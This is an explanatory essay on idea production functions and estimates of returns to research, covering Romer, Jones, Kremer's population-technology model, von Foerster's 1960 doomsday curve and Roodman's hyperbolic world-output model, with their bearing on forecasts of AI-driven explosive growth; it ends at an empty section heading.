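# Historical estimates of returns to idea production and their use in models of AI-driven growth

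## The idea production function and its parameters

Economists who study long-run growth estimate how much technological progress a given amount of research produces with an idea production function, an equation that links research effort and existing technology to the speed at which technology improves. Researchers have fitted versions of it to world population over many thousands of years, to patent counts, and to modern data on research spending and productivity. They usually summarize the results with one number, the returns to research effort, which is the percentage by which technology is higher in the long run when research effort is 1% higher.

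For decades this number mattered mainly to economists trying to explain why rich countries grow at a fairly steady pace. It now also matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence. If AI systems do research, better technology increases research effort, and the returns to idea production help determine whether progress then speeds up or slows down. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth becomes explosive when the feedback from automation is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

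### Why more people means more ideas for everyone

The theory starts from the nonrivalry of ideas, which means that one person's use of an idea leaves it just as available to everyone else. Most goods are rival, like a gallon of petrol, which can be burned only once. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, illustrates nonrivalry with oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, sugar and a few salts that saves children with diarrhoea. Each child needs a separate dose, but the same recipe works for every dose.

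*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) describes a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If it had also doubled the engineering time, and the extra hours had produced a 30-megabyte drive, twice as much of every input would have yielded three times as much storage. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it occurs whenever production combines ordinary goods with useful ideas.

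Population matters in this theory because more people looking for ideas will find more of them, and everyone can use all of them. A country that doubles its workforce must double its stock of computers to keep each worker as well equipped as before, but it doesn't need to double its stock of ideas. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the stock per head.

The relevant population is everyone who shares the ideas, which is rarely the population of a single country. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, points out that Luxembourg and Singapore do not grow only on what their own researchers invent. Patents restrict who may use an idea by law, and trade secrets do so by concealment, at least for a while, but the idea itself remains nonrival.

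### The equation

The version of the idea production function used from here on is:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is the productivity level. For a whole economy, economists usually measure it as total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain. For a single technology, A can be a measure of efficiency, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the inverse of the computing time a chess program needs to reach a given strength. I is research effort, which different studies measure as the number of people, the number of researchers, or research spending divided by researchers' wages. The growth rate is the percentage change in A per year. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the equation in this form and call it the Jones law of motion, after the economist Charles I. Jones.

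The exponent λ describes the returns to simultaneous research effort. When effort at one moment rises by 1%, progress speeds up by λ%. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds progress up by only about 41%, and doubling the pace takes four times as many. The usual explanation for a value below 1 is that people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

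Past discoveries enter through β (beta), which measures how fast ideas get harder to find. When A is 1% higher and effort stays the same, growth is β% slower. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that a fixed group of researchers can sustain, and if β is 3, doubling A cuts that rate to an eighth.

In older papers, the equation often gives the absolute increase in A instead of the percentage increase, with an exponent φ (phi) on A. The two forms are equivalent, with φ = 1 − β. If β = 0.5, then φ is also 0.5, and each doubling of A lets the same researchers add about 41% more to A per year, because earlier discoveries help them. Their percentage progress still slows by about 29%, because the level they are adding to has doubled. Ideas "get harder to find", in the sense that β measures, whenever percentage improvements become harder. Absolute improvements become harder too only when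 β exceeds 1, which makes φ negative.

θ (theta) is a scale factor that absorbs the units of A and I and the general productivity of research. A higher θ means faster progress from the same effort and technology. It has less influence than the exponents on the shape of the path: as Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains, θ changes the long-run outcome in degree, while the exponents can change what kind of growth occurs.

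The returns to research effort, r, equal λ divided by β. High returns can come from little duplication, from ideas that stay easy to find, or from both. In the long run, permanently doubling effort multiplies A by 2^r compared with the path it would otherwise have followed, so A is twice as high if r is 1 and four times as high if r is 2. This gap opens gradually, as the extra effort makes A grow faster until new ideas become hard enough to find to offset it.

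### From Romer's model to Jones's

Several well-known growth models are special cases of this equation. Setting both β and λ to zero gives growth at the constant rate θ. This is the older, exogenous view, in which technology improves for reasons outside the model.

Romer's 1990 model sets β = 0 and λ = 1. The growth rate is then θ times research effort, which Romer measured as the skills and education devoted to research. Ideas never become harder to find, so r is infinite and constant research effort produces constant percentage growth forever. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He made the assumption partly because it kept the mathematics simple and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were running out. He wrote that whether they would run out was an empirical question that the theory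 could not settle.

If growth is proportional to research effort, a permanent increase in effort should permanently raise the growth rate, and effort that keeps rising should make growth keep accelerating. Romer (1990) avoided this outcome by holding population and total human capital constant. Jones (1995) compared the prediction with data from industrialised countries and found that the number of scientists and engineers in research and development had grown exponentially, while economic growth rates showed no matching rise. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) later found falling research productivity in individual industries and firms as well.

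The other article, Jones (1995), on research-based growth models, kept research as the source of growth but made β greater than zero, so that rising research effort could go with steady growth. This change gave rise to semi-endogenous growth theory, in which ideas get harder to find and steady growth needs ever more research effort. It also gave policy much less influence than it had in Romer's model. A subsidy that moves more people into research still leaves the economy permanently richer, but it speeds up growth only for a time.

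### What steady growth requires

Suppose research effort grows at a steady rate of n per cent a year. The equation gives the growth rate of A as θ times I^λ divided by A^β. For that rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times n, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives:

long-run growth rate of A = (λ/β) · n = r · n

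Epoch AI quotes an r of 0.32 for the US economy from Bloom and colleagues. With that value, if effort grows at 4% a year, productivity growth tends towards about 1.3% a year. When A grows faster than r·n, ideas become harder to find faster than rising effort can offset, so growth slows. When A grows more slowly than r·n, effort more than offsets the added difficulty, so growth speeds up.

The same equation gives the increase in research effort needed to keep growth constant each time technology doubles. When A doubles, A^(−β) shrinks by a factor of 2^β. I^λ must rise by the same factor to compensate, so effort I must rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ), or 2^(1/r).

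| Returns to research effort (r) | Long-run growth of A if effort grows 4% a year | Effort needed to keep growth constant after A doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 1.3% a year | 8.7 times as much |
| 1 | 4% a year | 2 times as much |
| 5 | 20% a year | 1.15 times as much |

Both results depend only on the ratio of λ to β, which is also all that can be estimated from data on steady growth. If a technology improves half as fast as research effort grows, r is 0.5, but λ could be 1 and β 2, or λ could be 0.5 and β 1. Many published values of β therefore depend on an assumed λ. Jones, for example, assumes that λ is 1 and reports a β of roughly 3 for the US economy.

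However, an economy can take centuries to approach its long-run growth rate. Jones calculated how many years it takes to move halfway there when research effort is a fixed share of the population. If growth starts at 2% and the long-run rate is 1%, this takes 14 years when β is 3 and 203 years when β is 0.2. For a technology with a low β, even a century of data may come from the adjustment period, when r·n is a poor guide.

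There is also a limit on n, because research effort can outgrow the population for decades as a larger share of people become researchers, but that share cannot pass 100%. With human researchers, effort must eventually grow no faster than population, and growth in living standards depends on population growth. The derivation also treats β as constant. Jones sees no obvious reason why it should be, and compares research to a diamond mine in which rich veins alternate with poor ones.

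### When technology supplies its own researchers

So far, research effort has grown for reasons of its own. The result changes when progress in A itself creates the effort that produces further progress. Epoch AI considers a case in which AI systems do all the research on AI software. A is the efficiency of those systems, measured by how much human-equivalent research they can do with a given amount of computation, and the stock of computer hardware, c, stays fixed. Research effort is then c times A. Substituting this into the idea production function gives:

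growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

How growth behaves depends on the sign of the exponent λ − β. If λ is larger than β (equivalently, r > 1), each improvement adds more to research effort than to the difficulty of the next improvement, and growth accelerates. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, difficulty rises faster than research effort and growth slows, although A keeps rising.

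If A starts growing at 10% a year and λ is 1, then with r = 0.5 the first doubling of A takes 10 years and the second takes 20. With r = 1, every doubling takes about 7 years. With r = 1.25, the first doubling takes about six and a half years and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before. These doubling times add up to 50 years, at which point A becomes infinite in the equation.

Mathematicians call such a path hyperbolic and its end point a finite-time singularity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before that date. Growth would, however, keep accelerating for as long as the equation held.

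The date of the singularity depends on the separate values of λ and β, not just on their ratio r. In the last example, halving both leaves r at 1.25 but moves the singularity from 50 years away to 100. An estimate of r alone can therefore show whether a self-improving process accelerates, but not how fast.

The threshold of 1 also applies only to this feedback loop. Erdil and colleagues model an economy in which research effort consists of capital and output pays for more capital. Growth becomes hyperbolic when r plus α exceeds 1, where α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. If α is one third, an r above two thirds is enough. Epoch AI notes that holding hardware fixed makes the software test conservative, since more computers would mean more research effort. But the model also assumes that thinking alone drives progress. If researchers also need large computing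 experiments, and better software does little to reduce the computing power they require, the equation overstates the case for acceleration.

The published estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold. With the estimate of 0.32 for the US economy, self-driven research would slow down. Jones reports a β of about 0.2 for computer chips, which implies an r of about 5 if λ is 1, and self-driven research would then accelerate sharply. Both figures come from periods when people did the research, and they measure progress in different things. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on AI software research, attributes much of the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models. Anyone applying the equation to AI research therefore has to decide which estimate of r to use and whose research it should be based on.

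## Kremer's model of population and technology

For most of history, there are no figures for research spending or the number of researchers, but there are population estimates. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, used those estimates to test the link between people and ideas over a million years. He treated everyone as a potential inventor, so research effort equals world population. In a second equation, technology limits how many people the land can support. Together, the two equations predict that a larger population grows faster, which roughly matches the estimates until the 1960s.

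### Earlier forms of the argument

The claim that more people produce more ideas is much older than growth theory. In *Population's Effects on Technology and Productivity*, a chapter of *The Ultimate Resource 2*, the economist Julian Simon traces it at least to William Petty, who reasoned in 1682 that one ingenious person is more likely to turn up among four million people than among four hundred. Simon considered new knowledge the most important economic effect of extra people, large enough in the long run to outweigh all the costs of population growth. His examples of inventors include a dispatcher who finds a better way to deploy ten taxis and a drywaller who puts a motor on a hand-cranked lifting machine. If people like these account for much of technical progress, total population is a reasonable measure of research effort in periods without laboratories.

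By Kremer's account, Kuznets (1960) argued in *Population Change and Aggregate Output* that each person invents more in a larger population, where people have more intellectual contact and can specialise. He pointed to the concentration of innovation in cities. This would put λ, the returns to simultaneous effort in the idea production function, above 1.

The closest forerunner is a 1988 model by Ronald Lee, which also produced accelerating population growth. Lee drew on Ester Boserup's theory that people adopt new methods when their numbers outgrow what the old methods can support. Kremer doubted that necessity drove technological change. If it did, people should have put less effort into inventing as their incomes rose, yet over most of history incomes and the pace of technological change rose together.

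### The model step by step

The model begins with output, which depends on technology A, population P and a fixed amount of land. If the amount of land is set to 1, then:

output = A · P^(1−s)

income per person = A / P^s

Here s is land's share of output, which measures how strongly crowding reduces income. If s is one third, doubling the population with unchanged technology cuts income per person by about 21%.

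Population then adjusts to income, as Thomas Malthus had argued. Above some fixed level of income the population grows, and below it the population shrinks. This level need not be bare physical subsistence, and it can differ between countries. In the simple version of the model the adjustment is instantaneous, so income never leaves the fixed level and A must always be proportional to P^s. It follows that:

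growth rate of P = (1/s) · growth rate of A

With s at one third, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people at the same income.

The third step, the production of ideas, assumes that each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on population size and that everyone can use the result. The growth rate of A is therefore g times P, where g is research productivity per person. This is Romer's case, with λ = 1 and β = 0.

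Putting the steps together gives:

growth rate of P = (g/s) · P

In Kremer's model, the population's percentage growth rate doubles whenever its size doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before it. Under exponential growth, the percentage growth rate would stay constant. Kremer contrasts this with biologists' models of animals, in which populations grow exponentially when food is unlimited and more slowly as their numbers rise when food is limited.

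Kremer's model applies to the population of the world, or of any region cut off from the rest of it, because ideas cross borders, even if slowly. It therefore does not predict that large countries will be ahead of small ones. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, but it could use technologies that at least as many people had invented. This is part of Kremer's answer to an apparent problem for the third step, which is that populous countries have often been poor and technologically backward.

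Kremer also considers whether poor people invent less. Suppose each person's inventiveness rises with some power of income. Population growth then lowers income and makes each person less inventive, but with a land share of one third, the total number of inventions falls only if inventiveness rises faster than the cube of income. In a version with capital and a land share of one tenth, inventiveness would have to rise faster than the seventh power. Over long periods the problem disappears from the model, because population grows in response to better technology and income per person stays constant.

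Simon gives a more historical answer, arguing that China and India were too poor to educate many of their people and, following David Hume, that Europe's small competing states left inventors freer than a single empire did. In Kremer's model, such differences are differences in g. Kremer accepts that they may dominate comparisons between countries or over short periods, but assumes that they average out over very long periods.

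### The condition for accelerating growth

To allow for ideas that get harder to find, Kremer adopted a more general research equation from Jones. It is equivalent to the idea production function with population as research effort:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · P^λ

In a Malthusian economy A is proportional to P^s, so A^(−β) is proportional to P^(−sβ). Substituting this, and using the link between the two growth rates, gives:

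growth rate of P = constant · P^(λ − sβ)

When the population is 1% larger, research goes λ% faster because there are more inventors. But supporting those extra people requires technology that is s% better, where s is land's share, and this slows further progress by sβ%. Population growth accelerates if λ is larger than sβ, or equivalently if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are larger than s.

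This threshold is lower than the threshold of 1 for self-improving AI software. In a Malthusian economy with a land share of one third, a 1% improvement in technology increases research effort by 3%, compared with 1% in the software case.

Kremer considers the case where each person adds a constant absolute amount to A, so λ and β are both 1. If land's share, s, is one third, the population growth rate is proportional to P^(2/3), and growth still accelerates. He considers one third a generous figure because sharecropping landlords usually took less than half the crop and even very poor economies did some work other than farming. Once the model includes capital, he uses a land share of one tenth as an example, which raises the exponent to 0.9.

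The choice of the land share s matters more when returns are low. Epoch AI quotes an r of 0.32 for the modern US economy, which is just under one third and well above one tenth. In a Malthusian world with those returns, population growth would have slowed slightly as the population rose if s were one third, but accelerated if s were one tenth.

Land's share has also changed over time. *When Did Growth Begin* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870 and attributes much of the faster output growth of the Industrial Revolution to the falling importance of land in production. If β is positive, the exponent λ − sβ rises as land's share s falls, so population growth could have become more responsive to population without any change in how people found ideas.

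### Fitting the model to world population

Kremer divided the years from one million BC to 1990 into 37 periods and regressed the average annual population growth rate in each period on the population at its start. If technology had improved at a steady rate unaffected by population, the slope would be zero and the intercept positive. His simple model instead predicts a positive slope and an intercept of zero.

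Kremer found a slope of 0.524 percentage points per billion people, with a standard error of 0.026, and an intercept very close to zero. The regression accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. With s at one third, the slope means each billion people raise productivity by about 0.17% a year.

The fitted line can be compared with individual entries in his population table:

| Start of period | Population (millions) | Annual growth on the fitted line | Annual growth in the data |
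|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.02% | 0.14% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.33% | 1.81% |

The fitted line underestimates growth by about a fifth in both 1800 and 1960 and overestimates it in 1980. In 1000 BC, actual growth was almost six times the fitted rate, but this error hardly affects the regression because it is only about a tenth of a percentage point, and ordinary regression weighs errors by their absolute size. The R² of 0.92 therefore depends heavily on the rapid growth of the last two centuries.

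The periods also range from 10 years to 700,000 years, and growth averaged over a short period is noisier. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the slope barely changed, at 0.504, but R² fell to 0.62. Excluding data from before 200 BC gave slopes of 0.537 without weights and 0.548 with them. A regression on 11 periods of about 200 years each gave a much higher slope of 1.11. He expected this, since the model implies that growth speeds up within a period, and in a long period it can end far above its starting rate.

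The average rate of population growth over long periods had already increased before the Industrial Revolution. In Kremer's data, population grew by less than 0.001% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and by 0.073% a year from AD 1 to 1600.

Three other sets of world population estimates also give positive slopes of 0.522 (Edward Deevey), 0.497 (Colin Clark) and 0.816 (John Durand), although Durand's series has only five periods. These sets are rival reconstructions of the same past, so their agreement only shows that the result doesn't depend on one set of estimates. The slopes for single regions from 200 BC to 1975 are 1.55 for Europe, 1.21 for China and 4.08 for India, with R² between 0.30 and 0.78. The regional results are harder to interpret because these regions exchanged ideas with one another, so a region's population only roughly indicates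 how many people were inventing the things it used.

Random errors in the population figures should make the data fit the model less well. If historians underestimate the population at the start of a period, they also overestimate growth during that period, so small populations appear to grow faster than they did. Systematic errors could be a bigger problem, and scholars disagree about the early figures.

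A correlation between two rising series may also have other causes. Kremer found that the calendar year explains almost nothing when used in place of population, because population growth rose at an ever faster rate. But an exponential function of the year can displace population as the explanatory variable for some choices of the exponential rate. Kremer argued that few obvious economic variables grew exponentially over this period, and he looked for separate evidence by comparing landmasses that had lost contact with each other.

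Kremer also estimated the exponent λ − sβ without assuming that it equals 1. The weighted regressions gave 1.03 and 1.22, and the unweighted ones gave 0.91 and 1.43, all with standard errors of around 0.1. The estimates in each pair differ only in whether the sample includes the two periods that begin in 1970 and 1980. These two observations out of 37 change the unweighted estimate by about 0.5, several times the standard error. Kremer advised taking the estimates "with a grain of salt", since a fairly wide range of exponents fits the data almost equally well. However, all four estimates are far above zero, and any exponent above zero means that growth accelerates.

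### Separating λ from β

Even a perfect population series would give only the combination λ − sβ. If the exponent is 1 and land's share is one third, then λ = 1 + β/3, and every pair of values that satisfies this equation implies the same kind of population growth in a Malthusian economy. The pairs have very different implications for an economy in which population grows at a steady 1% a year for other reasons:

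| β | λ | r | Long-run productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | keeps accelerating |
| 3/5 | 6/5 | 2 | 2% a year |
| 3/2 | 3/2 | 1 | 1% a year |
| 6 | 3 | 1/2 | 0.5% a year |

On population history alone, r could be anything above one third.

To choose among these pairs, Kremer needed a second equation, and at Robert Lucas's suggestion he took it from modern growth. He assumed that modern economies are on their long-run path, where productivity grows at r times the growth rate of research effort. He put productivity growth at 2% a year and population growth in the economies with the most productive research at 1% a year. This gives:

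λ/β = 2% / 1% = 2, so λ = 2β

Substituting 2β for λ in λ − β/3 = 1 gives:

2β − β/3 = 1, so β = 3/5 and λ = 6/5

In the older notation, φ is 2/5. The value r = 2 comes entirely from the modern assumption, because r is the ratio of the two modern growth rates. The population record only determines the sizes of λ and β, given their ratio r. If land's share were one tenth instead of one third, β would be about 0.53 and λ about 1.05, but r would still be 2.

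The figure therefore depends on how well two round numbers describe the long run. With a β of 3/5, an economy adjusts slowly. In Jones's example, growth falling from 2% towards 1% would take about 68 years to get halfway, so modern growth rates may still be some way from their long-run values.

A larger difficulty is that research effort in modern economies has grown faster than population, as more people have become researchers. If effort had grown at 4% a year and productivity at 2%, r would be 0.5. With a land share of one third, fitting the population record would then require a λ of 3, which is hard to believe because it means that doubling the population would make progress eight times as fast. With a land share of one tenth, the same growth rates give a more ordinary λ of 1.25 and a β of 2.5. An r of 0.5 is thus compatible with Kremer's population data if land mattered less than in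 his main example.

Another solution also fits the population record, with λ at 0 and φ at 4 (a β of −3). In this solution, existing technology speeds up its own improvement, and population growth follows from technological progress without contributing to it. Kremer rejects it because technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, which with φ at 4 should have multiplied its growth rate by eight.

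He rules out every φ above 1 on similar grounds. With such a value, the growth rate would rise by a larger amount each year, even with a constant population. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century, so it should have risen by more than another 1.5 percentage points in the twentieth, to above 3.5%, but it did not.

This argument shows that φ is no higher than 1 today, but it doesn't rule out that φ was about 4 until recently and then fell. Kremer found such a fall implausible because it would mean that one discovery now does less to make the next one likely, even though systematic science has largely replaced tinkering.

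If φ has never exceeded 1, then β is zero or positive, so an exponent of about 1 requires λ to be at least about 1. Duplicated work would normally push λ below 1, so something must offset this effect. One possibility is the contact and specialisation that Kuznets described. Another, from growth models of the early 1990s, is that a larger population is also a larger market, which makes inventing more rewarding.

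### Why falling births end the acceleration

World population growth peaked at 2.02% a year in the 1960s and fell to 1.81% in the 1980s, although the population kept rising. The simple model can't produce this slowdown. Its equation implies an infinite population at a finite date, as Heinz von Foerster's earlier curve did.

Kremer's fuller model drops the assumption that population adjusts instantly and instead has it grow at a limited speed that depends on income. At low incomes, population grows faster as income rises, partly because fewer people die. Beyond a certain income, population growth slows because parents have fewer children. Kremer cites several explanations for this, including that parents with higher wages give up more income for the time they spend raising children, and that education reduces fertility.

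In this version, income can't stay fixed. As technological progress speeds up, population has to grow faster to hold income per person down, and people reproduce faster only if their income is somewhat higher. Income therefore rises gradually until population growth reaches its maximum. With a land share of one third and maximum population growth of 2% a year, population can keep pace with technology only while productivity grows by less than about 0.7% a year. Beyond that point, income per person rises faster and higher income reduces births, so population growth slows without famine or environmental collapse.

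Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, describes the older process as a loop in which ideas raise output, output supports more people, and people produce more ideas. He says this loop broke in about 1880, some eighty years before population growth peaked in Kremer's world figures. The two dates are compatible because Davidson is explaining growth in the most advanced economies, where output per person has risen by about 2% a year since 1900. World population growth kept accelerating for decades after families in those countries became smaller.

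What happens after the transition depends on β. If β is zero, Romer's result holds and a stable population is enough for steady progress. If β is positive and population grows at a steady rate n, then in Kremer's model:

long-run growth of income per person = (r − s) · n

The land share s enters because extra people still reduce the land available per person. With r = 2, s = 1/3 and population growth of 1% a year, income per person grows by about 1.7% a year. If population stops growing, long-run growth in income per person falls to zero, no matter how high r is.

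## Hyperbolic curves fitted to world population and output

Kremer's simple model implies that world population becomes infinite at a specific date, which can be estimated by fitting the curve to past data. In 1960, three researchers used a similar curve and arrived at Friday 13 November 2026. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) fitted a more elaborate model to gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy, and obtained a median date of 2047 for GWP becoming infinite.

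### How a growth equation yields a date

Both forecasts start from an equation in which the growth rate depends on a power of the level:

growth rate of y = s · y^B

Here y is population or output, and s is a scale factor, not land's share as in Kremer's model. The exponent B is the percentage by which the growth rate rises when y is 1% higher. B is 0 for exponential growth and 1 in Kremer's simple model.

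The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow 1/y^B instead of y. When y grows by 1%, 1/y^B shrinks by about B%. Its percentage rate of decline is therefore B · s · y^B, and multiplying this by 1/y^B itself gives a constant loss of s · B per year. After t years:

1/y^B = 1/y₀^B − s · B · t

where y₀ is the starting level. A positive number that loses the same amount every year must reach zero, and at that moment y is infinite. The wait is:

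years to infinity = 1 / (s · B · y₀^B) = 1 / (B · starting growth rate)

For any B above zero, y reaches infinity in a finite time because each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. When B is 1, each doubling takes half the time that remains before y reaches infinity. If y starts out growing at 2% a year, it reaches infinity in 50 years when B is 1 and in 500 years when B is 0.1.

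Kremer's regression slope, 0.00524 a year per billion people, is an example with B equal to 1. Starting from 0.9 billion people in 1800, the fitted line gives growth of 0.47% a year, and population becomes infinite 212 years later, in 2012. Starting from 3.02 billion in 1960, it gives growth of 1.58% a year, and population becomes infinite 63 years later, in 2023. The two dates would be the same if population had followed the line exactly. Starting from the 50 million people of 1000 BC gives a date of about 2820, because population was then growing much faster than the line implies.

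### The forecast for 13 November 2026

The physicist Heinz von Foerster published the 1960 forecast in *Science* with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They proposed that a larger human population may be better at overcoming the limits of its environment, because people communicate and cooperate. Biologists usually assumed instead that crowding slows population growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues let the growth rate vary with a power of population and estimated that power from the data.

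Their data were 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was:

population = 179 billion / (years remaining)^0.99

The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a B of about 1.01, and the fitted date of infinity was 2026.87, or mid-November 2026. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Roodman suspects that the three first chose the date informally, because once it is fixed, the rest of the fit is only a straight line on logarithmic scales.

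The exact day was a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the calculated date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. That margin covers only the uncertainty in fitting the curve, not the possibility that population would depart from it.

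Von Foerster and his colleagues supported their extrapolation by calculating that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30, using the population estimates available in their times. But the curve fails when extended far enough backwards, because it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The forecast held up for longer than its reputation suggests:

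| Year | Population on the 1960 curve | Actual population | Annual growth on the curve | Actual annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2023 | 54 billion | 8.1 billion | 29% | about 1% |

The actual figures for 1960 and 1980 are Kremer's, with growth averaged over the following decade. The 2023 population is the World Bank figure used in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025). As late as 1987, Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, finds that the formula worked until the 1990s. By then, however, population had been growing more slowly than the curve for more than a decade. It stayed above the curve only because it had grown so quickly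 in the 1950s and 1960s.

After that, the gap widened very fast. Shendruk calculated that population on the curve would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Actual growth was about 1% a year when Roodman wrote in 2020, half its late-1960s peak. At that rate, population would grow from 8.06 billion in 2023 to about 8.3 billion by November 2026.

Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected the singularity to happen and thought some form of self-regulation would keep population in check. The 1960 article did call for a control mechanism to hold the average family to slightly more than two children. World fertility has since fallen most of the way to that level without such a mechanism, from about 5 births per woman in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s.

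### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, studied output instead of population because he considered it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. His preferred series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total at 1990 prices, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion.

The early part of this series is derived mostly from population data. Roodman uses largely the same population estimates as Kremer, and for most dates before 1500 he fills in income per person by assuming it rose and fell with population. The series therefore shows world income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death. Because output before 1500 is estimated this way, a good fit to it does not independently support Kremer's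 result.

#### Why the shocks matter

Roodman's main innovation was his treatment of chance. In simplified form, his equation is:

growth rate of y = s · y^B + δ + random shock

where δ (delta) is a constant that allows for depreciation, such as lost knowledge or worn-out equipment. Kremer's regressions had also allowed for random error, but they added a separate error to each period's growth. Under hyperbolic growth, a shock does more than this. An epidemic that shrinks the economy also slows its growth afterwards, and an early invention speeds up everything that follows. The effects of a shock therefore build up over a long period in a way that a single added error doesn't capture.

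This matters because the gaps between observations range from nine years to thousands of years. Roodman points out that if an equation like Kremer's is correct for five-year periods, a different equation must be correct for ten-year periods, yet the regression uses the same one for both. He avoided the problem by using stochastic calculus to model small shocks that arrive continuously and affect later growth. When he tested both methods on simulated histories with a known B, the estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.136 with the older method and 0.05 with his.

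He also hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output only one possible outcome. But under the fitted equation, the probability that output never explodes, starting from its 2019 level, is about 1 in 10^69. This probability holds only if the equation is correct and remains so.

#### The estimates

| Data | B | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| GWP since 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
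| GWP since 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| World population since 10,000 BCE | about 0.5 | 2175 |

Roodman mildly prefers the third version. It leaves out the period before modern language, when ideas may have spread very differently, and it reduces the influence of short-run fluctuations in the yearly data. The standard error is 0.05 for B and 8 years for the date.

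Errors in the ancient figures make little difference to the forecast date of infinity. Roodman rescaled the series, changing the oldest values by a factor of almost three and the newest hardly at all. The median date moved only from 2047 to 2050 when he scaled the values down, and to 2043 when he scaled them up. Recent data matter much more. Extending the data from 2000 to 2019, a period of ordinary growth, delayed the forecast date from 2031 to 2047.

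Starting from the output of one million BCE, the million-year version of the model gives a 98% chance that the economy never takes off. Roodman suggests that the model may be roughly right and humanity was lucky, or that the model may leave out too much. It omits, for example, the Malthusian link between income and population, which would have stabilised the early economy.

#### Where the fit breaks down

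In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman simulated paths of output from 10,000 BCE, and actual output mostly stays between their 40th and 60th percentiles. In a harder test, he refitted the equation using only the data before each observation and checked where that observation fell among the new simulated paths. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, even though by then the fit included the earlier part of the surge. Under the model, each of these three results had a chance of less than one in ten, and if the shocks were independent, all three in a row would have had a chance of less than one in a thousand. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

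Since 1990, the errors have gone the other way, with four low values in a row. If shocks and depreciation are ignored, the formula for the date of infinity implies that an economy with a B of 0.55 that is 28 years from infinity is already growing at about 6.5% a year. World output grew by only about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over the period.

#### What B implies for the returns to research

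Roodman's B for population is about half of Kremer's 1.03, although the data are similar, so the choice of statistical method has a large effect on the implied returns to research effort, r. In Kremer's Malthusian model, the exponent B equals λ minus β times land's share. If λ is 1 and land's share is one third, a B of 1 means that ideas never get harder to find, and r is infinite. A B of 0.5 gives a β of 1.5 and an r of two thirds. With the same B and a land share of one tenth, r falls to 0.2.

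Roodman uses a different conversion, based on a model in which research effort is the amount of output spent on research. His preferred B for output then corresponds to a β of about 0.8, with a standard error of 0.18, and an r of about 1.25. He interprets this as roughly constant returns, meaning that a given outlay has added about the same absolute amount to technology throughout history. He also recalculated Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy from 1930 to 2015 in the same way and obtained a β of 4. He concludes that ideas may have become harder to find in recent decades, but that there is no clear trend over the longer period.

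Growth can still explode in his model when β is as high as 4, because higher output pays for more people, equipment and education as well as more research. In his illustrative version, this holds for any β below 10. In a simple example from his essay, an economy starts with one unit of every input and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it doubles its labour, equipment and skills, which doubles output, and doubles its technology, which doubles output again to four. With four times as much to invest, the next generation can triple every input, and output rises ninefold to 36. The result depends on labour growing along with the other inputs.

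#### How Roodman reads the forecast

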